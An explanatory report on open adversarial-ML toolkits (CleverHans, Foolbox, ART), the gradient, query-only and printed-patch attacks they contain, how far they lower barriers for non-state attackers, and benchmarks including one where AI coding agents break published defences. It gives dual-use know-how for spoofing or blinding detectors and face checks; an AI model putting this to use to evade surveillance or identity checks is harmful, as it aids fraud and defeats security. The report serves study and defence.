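# Off-the-shelf tools for attacking AI systems and their use by non-state actors

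## What does it mean to spoof or blind an AI system?

Adversarial machine learning is the branch of computer security that studies how to attack and defend systems that learn from data. These systems check faces for banks, read number plates, pick people out of camera footage and help to steer cars and drones. Much of the research on attacking them comes from universities and company laboratories, which often release their code so that others can test their own systems, but anyone can download it. Whether that is dangerous depends on what an attack has to achieve and which part of the system it has to get past.

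### From an input to a decision

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. A classifier is a model that sorts its inputs into classes. An image classifier receives a photograph as a long list of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel, and combines them into a score using weights fixed during training. A threshold turns the score into a decision, such as opening a gate only when the score is above the threshold. Object detectors look for many things in one picture. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review article, describes a detector's output as a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score.

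The easiest case to work through by hand is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 100 inputs, every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and any score above zero counts as a match. A photograph scores 0.4. An attacker changes every input by 0.05, lowering it where the weight is positive and raising it where the weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, but all 100 together lower it by 0.5. The score drops from 0.4 to −0.1, so the photograph no longer counts as a match.

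The attack works because the small changes all push the score in the same direction. If the attacker had tossed a coin to choose the direction of each change, most of the changes would have cancelled out and the score would typically have moved by about 0.05. To flip the decision by luck, at least 90 of the 100 tosses would have to fall the right way, which happens about once in 65 million billion tries. So a classifier that copes well with random noise such as grain and dust can still fail on a much fainter change computed to mislead it.

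Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general rule that the score moves by the change per input, times the average size of a weight, times the number of inputs. A photograph has many thousands of inputs, so each change can be tiny. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, shifting every pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction for the classifier. People could still read the digits, but the classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

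Deep neural networks have many layers of weights, so no single list of weights shows how each input affects the output. The attacker instead uses the gradient, a set of numbers, one for each input, that measure how much the model's error would grow if that input rose slightly. Training software already computes gradients, so anyone with a copy of the model can work out how to change the inputs to increase the error with little extra computation. Goodfellow and colleagues used a single gradient step to change the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph. Each pixel changed by about the smallest amount that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store.

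They concluded that networks fail because they are too nearly linear. That part of the argument has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly, and it failed. The original images and their altered versions lay in different linear regions, and the attack direction crossed more boundaries between regions than a random direction did. Another possible explanation is that models learn patterns that predict the right label but don't match anything humans perceive. The 100-input sum is exact for a linear classifier and gives a good intuition for why small changes add up. It isn't a full theory of deep networks, but attackers can fool a network without having such a theory.

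### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. Using one against a trained model is an evasion attack. In data poisoning, the attacker instead changes the data from which the model learns, so the model is flawed from the start. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard vocabulary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction. Evasion attacks are older than deep learning, and researchers were already describing their use against spam filters in 2004.

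Poisoning requires a way to get altered data into someone else's training set. Artists have one because companies collect their pictures from the web. In 2023, researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a free tool that lets artists corrupt what image generators learn from their work. Someone who wants to get past a particular camera usually can't influence its training data, so evasion is the realistic option.

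How hard it is to evade a model depends heavily on the attacker's access to it. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, including its weights. A black-box attacker doesn't, and can at most query the model and see its outputs. Some attackers fall in between, for instance because they know the model's design but not its weights. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical. Some recent black-box methods use the model's confidence scores, while others need only the final label, and they report that these methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker might well be able to send that many to a website that checks uploaded photographs, but not to a surveillance camera, because a passer-by never learns what score the software gave.

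The usual way round this is to use a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target that the attacker controls. The attacker builds a white-box attack on the surrogate and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real system. Attacks do transfer, but with less success. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' tests, a digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples built on it, but only 40.9% of those built on a larger, hardened version of the same network. Those two models had similar designs and had learned from the same digits, so an attacker guessing at a commercial product shouldn't count on doing better.

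Attackers can also use a surrogate for hardware, by practising on a device identical to the target. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a review of attacks on sensors, that most studies assume the attacker can do this. That is a fair assumption for a mass-market camera or drone, because the attacker can buy one off the shelf.

### Spoofing and blinding

Spoofing an AI system means making it perceive something false, such as another person's face or a wrong position, while blinding it means making it miss something that is there. Different fields use different terms for these attacks. *NaturalAE* (2020), a paper on physical attacks against object detectors, uses the terms "appearing attack" and "hiding attack", which come from earlier work. Face-recognition researchers call it impersonation when the system takes someone for a chosen other person, and dodging when it fails to recognise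 someone as themselves. Printed spectacle frames have done both in research tests.

*Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple case of blinding. Many detectors give each candidate box an "objectness" score, roughly the estimated probability that the box contains an object. Wu and colleagues trained patterns to lower this score, then tested them on printed posters and clothes. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that causes errors wherever it appears in the camera's view. Detectors are harder to attack than classifiers, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, because the attack has to succeed in many boxes of different sizes at once, and the print has to work as distance, angle and lighting change.

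Blinding an AI system means making it miss something while it keeps running. Security engineers distinguish attacks on availability, which stop people from using a service, from attacks on integrity, which leave it running but make it give wrong answers. A shirt that hides its wearer from a detector is an attack on integrity. An operator would easily notice a dead video feed, but here the camera still works and the detector still draws boxes around everyone else, so the operator has no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

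### The model, the sensor and the lens

People say that somebody "fooled the AI" in situations that have little in common. In one, a man wears a jumper with a computed pattern on it, and a detector doesn't draw a box around him. The camera has taken a good picture, and a guard looking at the screen can see him. The learned model has failed, and the jumper is called an adversarial example.

Xiao and colleagues describe how attackers have used ultrasound to give voice assistants commands that nobody in the room could hear. This works because microphones built for audible sound, which ends at about 20 kHz, also respond to ultrasound. The speech software may process the recording correctly, but the recording is false before it reaches any model. A forged satellite signal that gives a drone the wrong position is the same kind of attack.

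Paint on a lens blinds a system by blocking the true picture, without feeding in anything false. It works equally well on a camera with no AI behind it. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (2025) lists less permanent ways to blind a car's sensors, including fog machines and artificial snow.

The literature does not separate these kinds of attack consistently. Xiao and colleagues leave printed adversarial examples out of their review because such attacks do not exploit any flaw in the sensor. *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), a review of sensor spoofing against cars, drones and other robots, counts stickers as "camera spoofing" but leaves out jamming, which blocks a sensor's data without replacing it. Some cases are also borderline. A very bright light can drive an optical sensor to its maximum output, which is an attack on the sensor but has much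 the same effect as paint.

The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Retraining the model may help against the jumper, but it does nothing about a forged signal, which calls for better sensors or for signals that the receiver can authenticate. A painted lens has to be cleaned. The toolkits (software libraries of ready-made attacks, usually with defences and tests included) are mainly relevant to the jumper, and painting a lens doesn't require one.

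### Presentation and injection

A presentation attack on an identity check shows a real sensor a false face or object, such as a mask or a photograph held up to a phone. An injection attack bypasses the sensor and feeds false data into the system in place of the sensor's output. NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity gives a forged video of a user as one example of injection. A deepfake, an AI-generated video of somebody's face, can be used in either attack. Playing it on a tablet in front of the camera is a presentation attack, while feeding it into the system in place of the camera's stream is an injection attack.

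Testing is divided the same way. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), covers only attacks at the capture device. A separate specification, iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, excludes presentation testing. A bank therefore can't tell from a supplier's pass on the presentation test how the product handles injected video.

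"Injection" has other meanings in related work. Xiao and colleagues use "signal injection" for physical signals aimed at a sensor, such as the ultrasound above, and "prompt injection" is an attack on language models through text.

Most presentation attacks involve no computed pattern. Vassilev and colleagues still classify masks, deepfakes and photographs of other people as real-world evasion attacks, along with the wigs that US prosecutors say a New Jersey man wore to get fake driving licences past a face check. This fits their definition, but it means that a count of "evasion attacks" can be large even if none of them was made with a toolkit.

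### What "off-the-shelf" covers

"Commercial off-the-shelf" is a term from government purchasing with a legal definition in the United States. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *22.1801 Definitions* (2026) defines such an item as a commercial product that is sold in substantial quantities on the open market and that the government can buy in the same form as everyone else.

The attack toolkits fit this definition badly because they are free research software that nobody sells in any quantity. However, *Software Development and Open Source Software* (2022), a memorandum from the Department of Defense's chief information officer to senior staff, counts open-source software as "commercial computer software". The US Navy decided in 2007 to treat it as commercial off-the-shelf when it meets the definition, according to CSIAC's *Open Source Software Is Commercial*. These rulings are meant to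 keep officials from overlooking free software when they buy. They have no bearing on how easy a tool is to use, which is what matters to an attacker.

Off-the-shelf tools are those a person can get ready-made, either as free toolkits or as finished products and services. To use a toolkit, a person must be able to program, have a suitable model to run it on and, for a physical attack, be able to turn the resulting file into an object that works. Finished products and services require only money. They include clothing with patterns meant to confuse cameras, covers that obscure number plates, and fraud services. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *The Dangerous Deepfake Duo* describes sites selling templates for forged identity documents as "just a search term away". The company sells identity checks, so it has a reason to stress the threat, but this claim is easy to check. Someone who buys a patterned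 shirt, however, has no simple way to find out whether it works on a given camera.

### Who counts as a non-state actor

A non-state actor is a person or group not acting for a government. The term covers criminals and armed groups, as well as activists, hobbyists and people who want privacy. The distinction is less clear when a government pays or directs a group that claims to be independent.

Attackers' motives vary so much because an attack simply produces a wrong output, which different people can use for different purposes. A false match on a face check can let a fraudster collect somebody else's unemployment benefit. A missed match might let a burglar work undisturbed or keep the police from adding a demonstrator's name to a list. The burglar and the demonstrator could use the same printed shirt, so its pattern would not reveal the wearer's motive.

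Strictly speaking, academic researchers are non-state actors too, and they have produced most of the published attacks. Their work shows that an attack is possible, usually with equipment, time and permission that other people lack. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers demonstrated several well-known evasions of commercial malware and email filters, but that no attacks in the wild resulted.

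## What is in the open toolkits?

The three most cited toolkits are the free Python libraries CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). Research groups wrote them to measure how easily a model breaks, which required collecting working attacks in one place.

### CleverHans, Foolbox and ART

The first toolkit was CleverHans, released in October 2016 by OpenAI and Pennsylvania State University. If a researcher reports that a model did well against adversarial examples, the model may be robust, or the researcher may have programmed a weak attack. Goodfellow, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *cleverhans v0.1*, argued that researchers cannot compare such results unless they all run the same attack code. The first version had one defence and one attack, the single gradient step that Goodfellow had published two years earlier. The developers asked users to report the version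 number and attack settings with every result, and treated any bug fix that changed a benchmark score as a major new version.

CleverHans is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, according to the project's README on Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects. The horse had only learned to read the people around him, and a model can likewise score well on a test without having learned the task.

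Foolbox followed in 2017 from the University of Tübingen. In *Foolbox*, Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) measure a model's robustness by the smallest change to an input that makes the model err, averaged over many inputs. Finding the true minimum is close to impossible in practice, so they recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change that any of them finds. The result is an upper limit, because a better attack might find a smaller change, so a model can look more robust than it is. Foolbox therefore started with more than 15 attacks, whereas CleverHans had started with one. Many of its attacks also search for the right strength automatically, so the user does not have to choose it.

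IBM released ART in April 2018 and announced it at the RSA security conference. *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* (Nicolae and Sinn, 2018) presented it as a library for defending neural networks. In its launch post, quoted in TechTarget's *IBM's new AI toolbox is designed to protect AI systems*, IBM said ART differed from similar projects mainly in its "focus on defense methods" and on ways to combine them. ART was at first mainly for image recognition. Version 1.0 added support for conventional models and tabular data, the form much business data takes.

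IBM later gave the project to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software. By then ART covered four kinds of threat defined on IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page: evasion, poisoning, extraction (stealing a model by querying it) and inference (attacking the privacy of the training data).

All three libraries carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the code for any purpose as long as they keep the copyright notice. American defence and intelligence agencies paid for part of the work. The Army Research Laboratory supported CleverHans, the intelligence research agency IARPA supported Foolbox, and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA supported ART.

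### A wrapper and a menu

The libraries have much the same design. Rauber and colleagues divide the making of an adversarial example, or altered input, into four parts: a model, a criterion for success, a measure of distance and an attack algorithm. The criterion might be any wrong label, one particular wrong label, or a score below some threshold. A user can change one part without changing the others.

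The wrapper, a thin layer of code around the user's model, makes a toolkit convenient. Frameworks for building models, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, each have their own commands. The wrapper hides these differences behind a few standard functions. One returns the model's predictions for an input, and for neural networks another returns the gradient. Each attack calls only these functions, so a single version of it runs on models from any supported framework. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes wrappers for ten machine-learning libraries or versions of them, and one more for any Python function that returns predictions.

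That last wrapper is the least demanding, since the user needs only the model's predictions and no access to its internals. Someone with a copy of the model can use every attack in the toolkit, while someone who can only query it through a website is limited to the query-only attacks. A street camera gives a passer-by no predictions, so an attacker has to run the toolkit on a surrogate model. Foolbox supports this with a composite model that takes its predictions from one model and its gradients from another.

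### The attacks

**One gradient step.** The oldest attack in the toolkits is also the shortest to write down:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, g is the gradient of the model's error and ε is the amount by which each pixel may change. "Sign" means that only the direction of each gradient value counts. The earlier example of the 100-input classifier used this calculation with ε equal to 0.05. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker takes the gradient of the error for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. In face recognition, causing any wrong match is called dodging, and causing a chosen one is called impersonation. The attack needs only one gradient per image, so it is fast enough to produce thousands of adversarial examples for training.

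**Repeated steps.** A deep network is not linear, so the best direction changes as the image changes. Iterated attacks take many small steps and compute a new gradient after each:

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + α · sign(gₖ))

Here α is the step size, and P pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. The basic iterative method and projected gradient descent both work this way. In ART, the basic iterative method is projected gradient descent without a random starting point.

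Unlike the attacks above, which fix the size of the change and look for the worst error, some attacks look for the smallest change that causes a given error. In the 100-input example, changing every input by 0.04 is enough to bring the score to exactly zero, so the earlier attack's change of 0.05 was larger than necessary. For a linear classifier, finding the smallest change takes a single division. DeepFool, a standard method, treats a deep network as if it were linear near the current image and steps to the nearest boundary between two labels. It repeats this step because the linear approximation is not exact.

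The attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner turns the search into one minimisation:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′)

The first term is the size of the change. The second is a penalty that falls to zero once the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and c sets how much the penalty counts. ART searches for a suitable value of c, because if c is too small the software finds a change too small to fool the model, and if c is too large the change is bigger than necessary.

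An attacker can keep a change "small" by limiting the largest change to any pixel, the total change, or the number of pixels altered. If the inputs of the 100-input classifier run from 0 to 1, changing one of them all the way lowers the score by at most 0.1, so altering only four could be enough. The saliency map attack alters few pixels by ranking them by influence and changing the most influential first. It leaves a few conspicuous dots, while the gradient step leaves a faint haze over the whole picture.

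An attacker who can query a model but can't see its internals can still estimate the gradient by changing one input at a time slightly and measuring how the score changes. For the 100-input classifier, this takes 101 queries, one for the original photograph and one for each input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the same method would take 150,529 queries. ART includes a method that estimates the gradient from far fewer.

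The boundary attack works even if the model reveals only its final label and no score. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original in small steps, rejecting any step that restores the right label. Rauber and colleagues, who devised the attack, report that it finds changes as small as the best gradient methods do, but it needs many queries. ART also has HopSkipJump, a later version designed to need fewer.

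**Patches and other reusable changes.** The attacks described so far compute a change for a single image, so they don't help somebody in front of a camera, who can't recompute a pattern for every frame. A universal perturbation is one fixed change that causes errors on a large share of images. An adversarial patch confines the change to a small printed area. To make one, the software pastes a pattern into many pictures at different places, sizes and angles, and adjusts it to raise the average score of the label the attacker wants. Nicolae and colleagues call this averaging over random transformations a key ingredient of attacks that still work after being printed and photographed. The toolkits can't show how often such attacks do work under those conditions.

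Some attacks in the toolkits are much cruder. ART has one that rotates and shifts the image, and Foolbox has several that only add random noise, blur the image or reduce its contrast. These are useful as a check, because a model that fails on slightly blurred images can fail without an attacker.

### Defences and scores

Nicolae and colleagues sort ART's defences against evasion into three kinds. Hardening makes the model more robust, usually through adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. Preprocessing tries to remove faint changes from the input before the model receives it, for example by storing each pixel with fewer brightness levels, replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours, or compressing the image as a JPEG. Runtime detection adds a second model that flags suspicious inputs.

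A preprocessing defence may look strong only because it breaks the calculation of the gradient, which the attack uses to decide how to change the input. ART therefore carries the gradient back through the defence, or approximates it where the defence has no gradient of its own.

ART can inspect training data for poisoning. It feeds the examples through the trained network, takes the values in the last hidden layer and splits each class into two groups. In a poisoned class the groups tend to differ, because the network reaches the same label for two different reasons. In one demonstration on handwritten digits, the images labelled as fives split into two groups, one of which consisted of fours with a small dot in the corner. The dot was a backdoor, a mark that makes the network give the attacker's label. The method produces two groups even from clean data, so someone still has to decide whether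 either is poisoned.

The toolkits also measure robustness. ART's "empirical robustness" is the average size of the successful changes, each divided by the size of its input. The average leaves out images on which the attack failed. If an attack fools a model on 2 images out of 100, both with tiny changes, the model gets a very low score even though the attack failed on the other 98. The score therefore means little without the attack's success rate.

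Another score, CLEVER, estimates a size below which no change to the input can alter the label. It relies on random sampling, so the estimate is not guaranteed to be correct. For some models built from decision trees, ART can verify robustness directly.

### How much each library holds

Catal and Günther (2024) compared the contents of seven libraries as of 26 June 2024 in their paper on AdvSecureNet, a newer toolkit. The table gives their counts for the three main libraries and the latest release of each.

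| Library | First release | Attacks | Defences | Evaluation measures | Latest release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | October 2016 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 4.0.0 (July 2021) |
| Foolbox | 2017 | 31 | none | 2 | 3.3.4 (March 2024) |
| ART | April 2018 | 60 | 37 | 5 | 1.20.1 (July 2025) |

ART is clearly the broadest, but I would not read 60 attacks as 60 different ways past a camera.

Several of the attacks are closely related, like the two iterated methods above. One item in ART's 2018 list, the virtual adversarial method, was designed to make training data, not to cause errors. The total of 39 for SecML, another library in the comparison, includes attacks taken from CleverHans and Foolbox.

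Catal and Günther also timed the libraries on a consumer graphics card. A 20-step iterated attack on the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, took 11 minutes with ART, or about 75 images a second, and just under 4 minutes with either Foolbox or CleverHans. Their own toolkit has only eight attacks, but a user can run it by typing commands and editing a settings file, while the older libraries require writing a short program.

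### Use and upkeep

ART had about 1.9 million downloads by June 2026, including 27,716 in the previous 30 days, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page. The count includes automated downloads. Software projects often reinstall every library they depend on each time they run their tests, and a project that does so nightly can add 30 downloads a month without any new users. The total shows that ART is in regular use, but not how many people use it or why.

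The other two are much less active. CleverHans had 1,707 downloads a month in late 2025, and Foolbox had 4,305 a few months later, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Foolbox Native* page. Neither had received code changes in the preceding year. CleverHans still has more GitHub stars than ART, because stars are bookmarks that people rarely remove. DepScope's *cleverhans* page still listed the 2021 release as the latest in May 2026, and the *Foolbox* page on PyPI, Python's public package index, still listed version 3.3.4 in December 2026.

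The attack formulas in an abandoned library work as well as they ever did, but the library loses compatibility with current models. Foolbox's developers test it with PyTorch 1.10.1, a version from 2021, so someone with a newer model may first have to repair the wrapper that connects it to the library.

ART is more up to date. Version 1.19.0 added two recently published evasion attacks and a new detector of adversarial examples. Methods from papers usually become packaged tools through releases like this. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* page lists support for YOLO version 8 and later, a popular family of object detectors that can detect people and vehicles in camera footage. This probably matters more to someone testing surveillance software than another variant of the gradient step. The same release dropped two old frameworks and the attacks that existed only for them.

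Even so, ART's development may be slowing down. In June 2026 the latest release listed was still version 1.20.1, from July 2025, and the code had not been updated for 180 days, according to OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* page.

That version also has a security hole. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* entry describes a flaw in the part of ART that works with Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs on servers. This component opens model files without a safety restriction, so a malicious file can run commands on the machine that loads it. Release Alert's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10. The flaw affects every version up to 1.20.1, and in June 2026 there was no newer release to switch to. It is unrelated to adversarial examples, and someone who runs ART on a laptop without Kubeflow doesn't use the faulty component.

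### Testing tools for language models

Many of the newer tools are built for language models. In June 2023, Leon Derczynski of the IT University of Copenhagen released garak, a free tool that scans chatbots and similar systems for weaknesses. Nvidia now maintains it under the Apache licence, which is about as permissive as the MIT licence. Version 0.17.0 came out in September 2026, more than five years after the last CleverHans release. In February 2024, Microsoft announced PyRIT, an open framework that automates the same kind of testing.

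Garak's design resembles that of the older libraries. "Generators" wrap the system under test, "probes" supply the attacks and "detectors" check whether an attack worked. Checking is harder for text than for images, where the label is either right or wrong, because a detector has to classify a paragraph of text as a failure or not and can get this wrong. The tester doesn't need gradients, only a system that takes text and returns text. Tools like garak are of little use for getting past a camera, and someone trying to do that still has to use the older libraries or work without a toolkit.

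## How much do the toolkits lower the barrier to an attack?

A user with a toolkit and an ordinary graphics card can produce tens of thousands of adversarial examples in a few minutes. This helps most when computation is the hard part, as it often is for people testing their own models. Computing the attack is only one of seven steps for someone trying to get past another party's system.

### The seven steps

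An attacker has to choose a target, find out which model it runs, get that model or a surrogate, compute the attack, make a physical object or signal, deliver it, and check whether it worked. The object might be a printed shirt that hides the wearer from a shop's cameras.

A customer wearing a shirt patterned to fool a detector needs to know whether any software analyses the cameras' pictures. If the cameras only record, so that a guard can look at the footage after a theft, the shirt does nothing to hide the wearer. If there is a detector, the customer can't easily tell which one. The casing may carry the camera maker's name while the detection runs on a server with another company's software, and an update can replace the model without any visible change.

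The shop won't share its model, so the attacker needs a surrogate, and a good one may not be hard to find. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, and 48.1% said they take a third-party model and train it further on their own data. An attacker who guesses the starting model might therefore be able to download a model closely related to the target.

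But a wrong guess can make the attack fail. Zhu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, note that researchers usually build a physical patch for a single model, and that such patches transfer poorly to other detectors. Their method optimises one patch against several detectors at once to exploit weaknesses the detectors share. Anyone copying this approach has to obtain and run several models.

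The toolkit automates most of the next step, the computation. The user doesn't have to derive or program the formulas, which would take specialist training. The user still has to connect the surrogate to the toolkit's wrapper, pick an attack and decide how large a change to allow.

The attacker then has to print the pattern on a shirt, and the attack can be much less effective in front of a real camera than it was on digital images. Walking past the camera takes no skill, but the wearer has little control over distance and angle, and a thief may get only one try.

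Finding out whether the attack worked may be the hardest step. An attacker testing a pattern on their own computer can see within seconds whether it fools the detector. In a shop, a thief who wears the pattern on a shirt and isn't stopped can't tell whether it fooled the detector or the guard was away. Without that feedback, the attacker has no way to improve the pattern.

A toolkit removes more of the barrier when the target is a website that checks uploaded photographs, because computation is a much larger share of the work. The attacker doesn't have to print anything, delivers the attack by uploading a file, and usually gets a response from the site.

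### How much access outsiders have

Many research papers assume that the attacker has the model or can query it freely. Grosse and colleagues checked this assumption by asking 271 practitioners what outsiders could access in one of their projects. They recruited participants through LinkedIn, Twitter and online communities for an anonymous survey, which ran between April and July 2023.

Of the respondents, 75.5% said that outsiders had no access to the model itself, and 7.7% said that it was public. Only 4.1%, about 11 people, gave outsiders both the model and a way to submit inputs, which makes white-box evasion possible. Black-box evasion, which needs only queries, was possible against the systems of 34.6%. A stranger could therefore use a toolkit's full range of attacks on very few of these systems, and its query-only attacks on roughly eight times as many.

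Limits on queries reduce that larger group further. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In the survey, 36.5% of respondents allowed no queries, 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, and 15.6% set no limit. Grosse and colleagues compared this with a published overview of black-box evasion attacks, in which the attacks in eight papers needed 100 to 1,000 queries and those in only two needed fewer than 100. Most of these attacks would therefore work against the systems with no limit and run out of queries on the stricter ones.

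Another 7.4% of respondents let outsiders submit inputs but gave no access to the outputs, the model or the training data. The person in front of the shop's camera has only this level of access and has to rely on a surrogate model. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on how well attacks transfer when the attacker knows neither the model nor its data.

The percentages are probably somewhat low, because they are shares of all 271 respondents, and about a quarter left at least one access question blank. They also count only public access, and an employee or client may have more. The respondents worked in many industries, including healthcare, cybersecurity and car manufacturing, so the survey doesn't show how open face checks or surveillance cameras are. Respondents who knew more about AI security did not keep their systems more closed. This suggests that companies keep their models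 private mainly for reasons other than security, such as protecting a product, and that the protection against evasion is a side effect.

### How well the toolkits compute an attack

An attacker who has a suitable model still depends on the quality of the toolkit's code. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) measured this by running different implementations of the same attacks under the same conditions. It covered 20 gradient-based attacks, using versions from six libraries, including ART, Foolbox and CleverHans, and the inventors' own code where available. The resulting 102 implementations were tested on nine image classifiers, some of them hardened against attack. The paper reports 815 runs in total, although its breakdown by dataset adds up to 650.

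Each attack could make up to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes, which produce a prediction, and backward passes, which produce a gradient. With few exceptions, the attacks ran on their default settings, as a beginner would run them.

A plain success rate says little about an attack's quality, because almost any attack succeeds if it may change the image enough. Cinà and colleagues therefore devised an "optimality" score, which measures how close an attack comes to the smallest change that fools the model. Like Foolbox's developers, they estimate that minimum by taking the smallest change that any of their attacks found for each image. They plot the model's accuracy against the size of change allowed, and compare the areas under the curves:

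optimality = (B − A) / (B − A*)

A is the area for the attack being scored, A* is the area for the best known result on each image, and B is the area if no attack worked.

For example, suppose a model gets four images right, and the smallest known changes that fool it are 1, 2, 3 and 4 units. The scale stops at 4 units, where the best attacks have fooled the model on every image, so B is 4. The other areas are averages of the changes, so A* is 2.5. Another attack needs one more unit on every image, so its changes are 2, 3, 4 and 5, but the 5 counts as 4 because the scale stops there. Its area is 3.25, so its optimality is (4 − 3.25) / (4 − 2.5), or 50%, even though it fools the model on all four images when the size of the change is unlimited.

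The most striking gap was for APGD, a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. On CIFAR-10, the inventors' code scored 90.9% and ART's version 26% when the measure was the total change to the image. ART's version starts from five random points by default, compared with one in the original, so it reached the test's limit before it had tried smaller changes. A user without that limit could let it run longer and would probably close part of the gap. The gap was much smaller, 97.5% against 77.5%, when the measure was the largest change to any pixel.

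A user can't avoid the problem by always choosing the inventors' code. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the inventors' version of APGD scored 39.1% on the largest-change measure, while the version in AdvLib, another of the six libraries, scored 97%. The two versions used different formulas for the error that the attack tries to increase.

The best implementations came mostly from AdvLib, Foolbox or the attacks' inventors, and seldom from ART or CleverHans. ART has the most attacks, but often not the strongest versions of them. Foolbox also had weak spots, and its version of one attack fooled the CIFAR-10 models on only about 40% of images, however large the change. The best attack for altering few pixels, σ-zero, came from its inventors' code rather than a library.

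Cinà and colleagues also report five programming errors. The three that they describe in the main text, in TorchAttacks, Foolbox and one inventor's original code, all make an attack crash, which the user at least notices. But ART's version of APGD finished its run and fooled the models on 98.8% of images in the same test in which its optimality was about 26%. A beginner who looked only at the success rate would think the attack had gone almost perfectly. To spot the weakness, they would have to know roughly what score to expect, or run a second version and compare.

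*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary, warns against "naive reliance on off-the-shelf attack implementations". The warning is about a company that tests its model with a weak attack, sees little damage and declares the model safe. An attacker has a different problem, because if the shirt fails, the cause could be the toolkit's settings, a poor surrogate, a robust target or the printing, and a beginner has little chance of working out which.

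However, low optimality matters less to an attacker than to a tester. A tester wants the smallest change that makes the model fail, but an attacker who prints an adversarial pattern on a shirt can make it as garish as they are willing to wear. AttackBench also gave every attack full access to the model and tested only digital images, so its scores don't measure how likely an attacker is to fool a real camera.

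Newer software can supply some of the judgement that a beginner lacks. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes an open-source framework for adversarial robustness testing (the "ART" in its name) that chooses attacks automatically and moves on to stronger ones in stages. It also warns the user when a model may look robust only because its gradients are misleading. In tests on published CIFAR-10 models, 92% of these warnings were correct, though that figure doesn't measure how many misleading results the framework missed. The framework also tries several kinds of change to the input. Talluri found that leading models were 23.5 percentage points less robust against the worst kind than against the average, so trying them all helps to find a model's weaknesses.

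### What AI coding agents change

A coding agent is a language model that writes programs, runs them and fixes its mistakes. If agents can do the work of a specialist in adversarial machine learning, an attacker may not need to know how to program.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having agents try to break published defences against adversarial examples. The agent receives the defence's source code and 1,000 images, and must return versions of the images altered by no more than a fixed amount. It succeeds if the defended model's accuracy on these images falls below half its normal level.

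To collect defences for the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues narrowed 612,495 papers to 211 that described distinct defences and had public code, but they could get the code from only 46 of them to run. Most of the rest relied on outdated libraries or lacked instructions. The researchers were experts and spent a few hours on a typical failure, so an amateur who downloads research code would probably do worse. The 46 papers yielded 51 working defences. The benchmark also includes 24 defences from a Google self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse.

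General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built a specialised agent that worked in four stages: get the defended model to run, obtain a usable gradient from it, try a single gradient step, and extend this to repeated steps. This agent broke 11 of the 51 real defences when it ran on the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The agent failed 40 times. In 20 cases it could not get the model to run in the required form, and in 9 it could not make a gradient available. In another 9, the single-step attack failed because the gradient pointed in no useful direction. Only 2 attempts failed in going from one step to many. The toolkits' ready-made formulas cover those last two stages, so they would have helped with few of these failures. Most of the skill was in connecting awkward code to an attack and recognising a useless gradient.

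No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the outdated first version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Attempts were cheap, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the language model.

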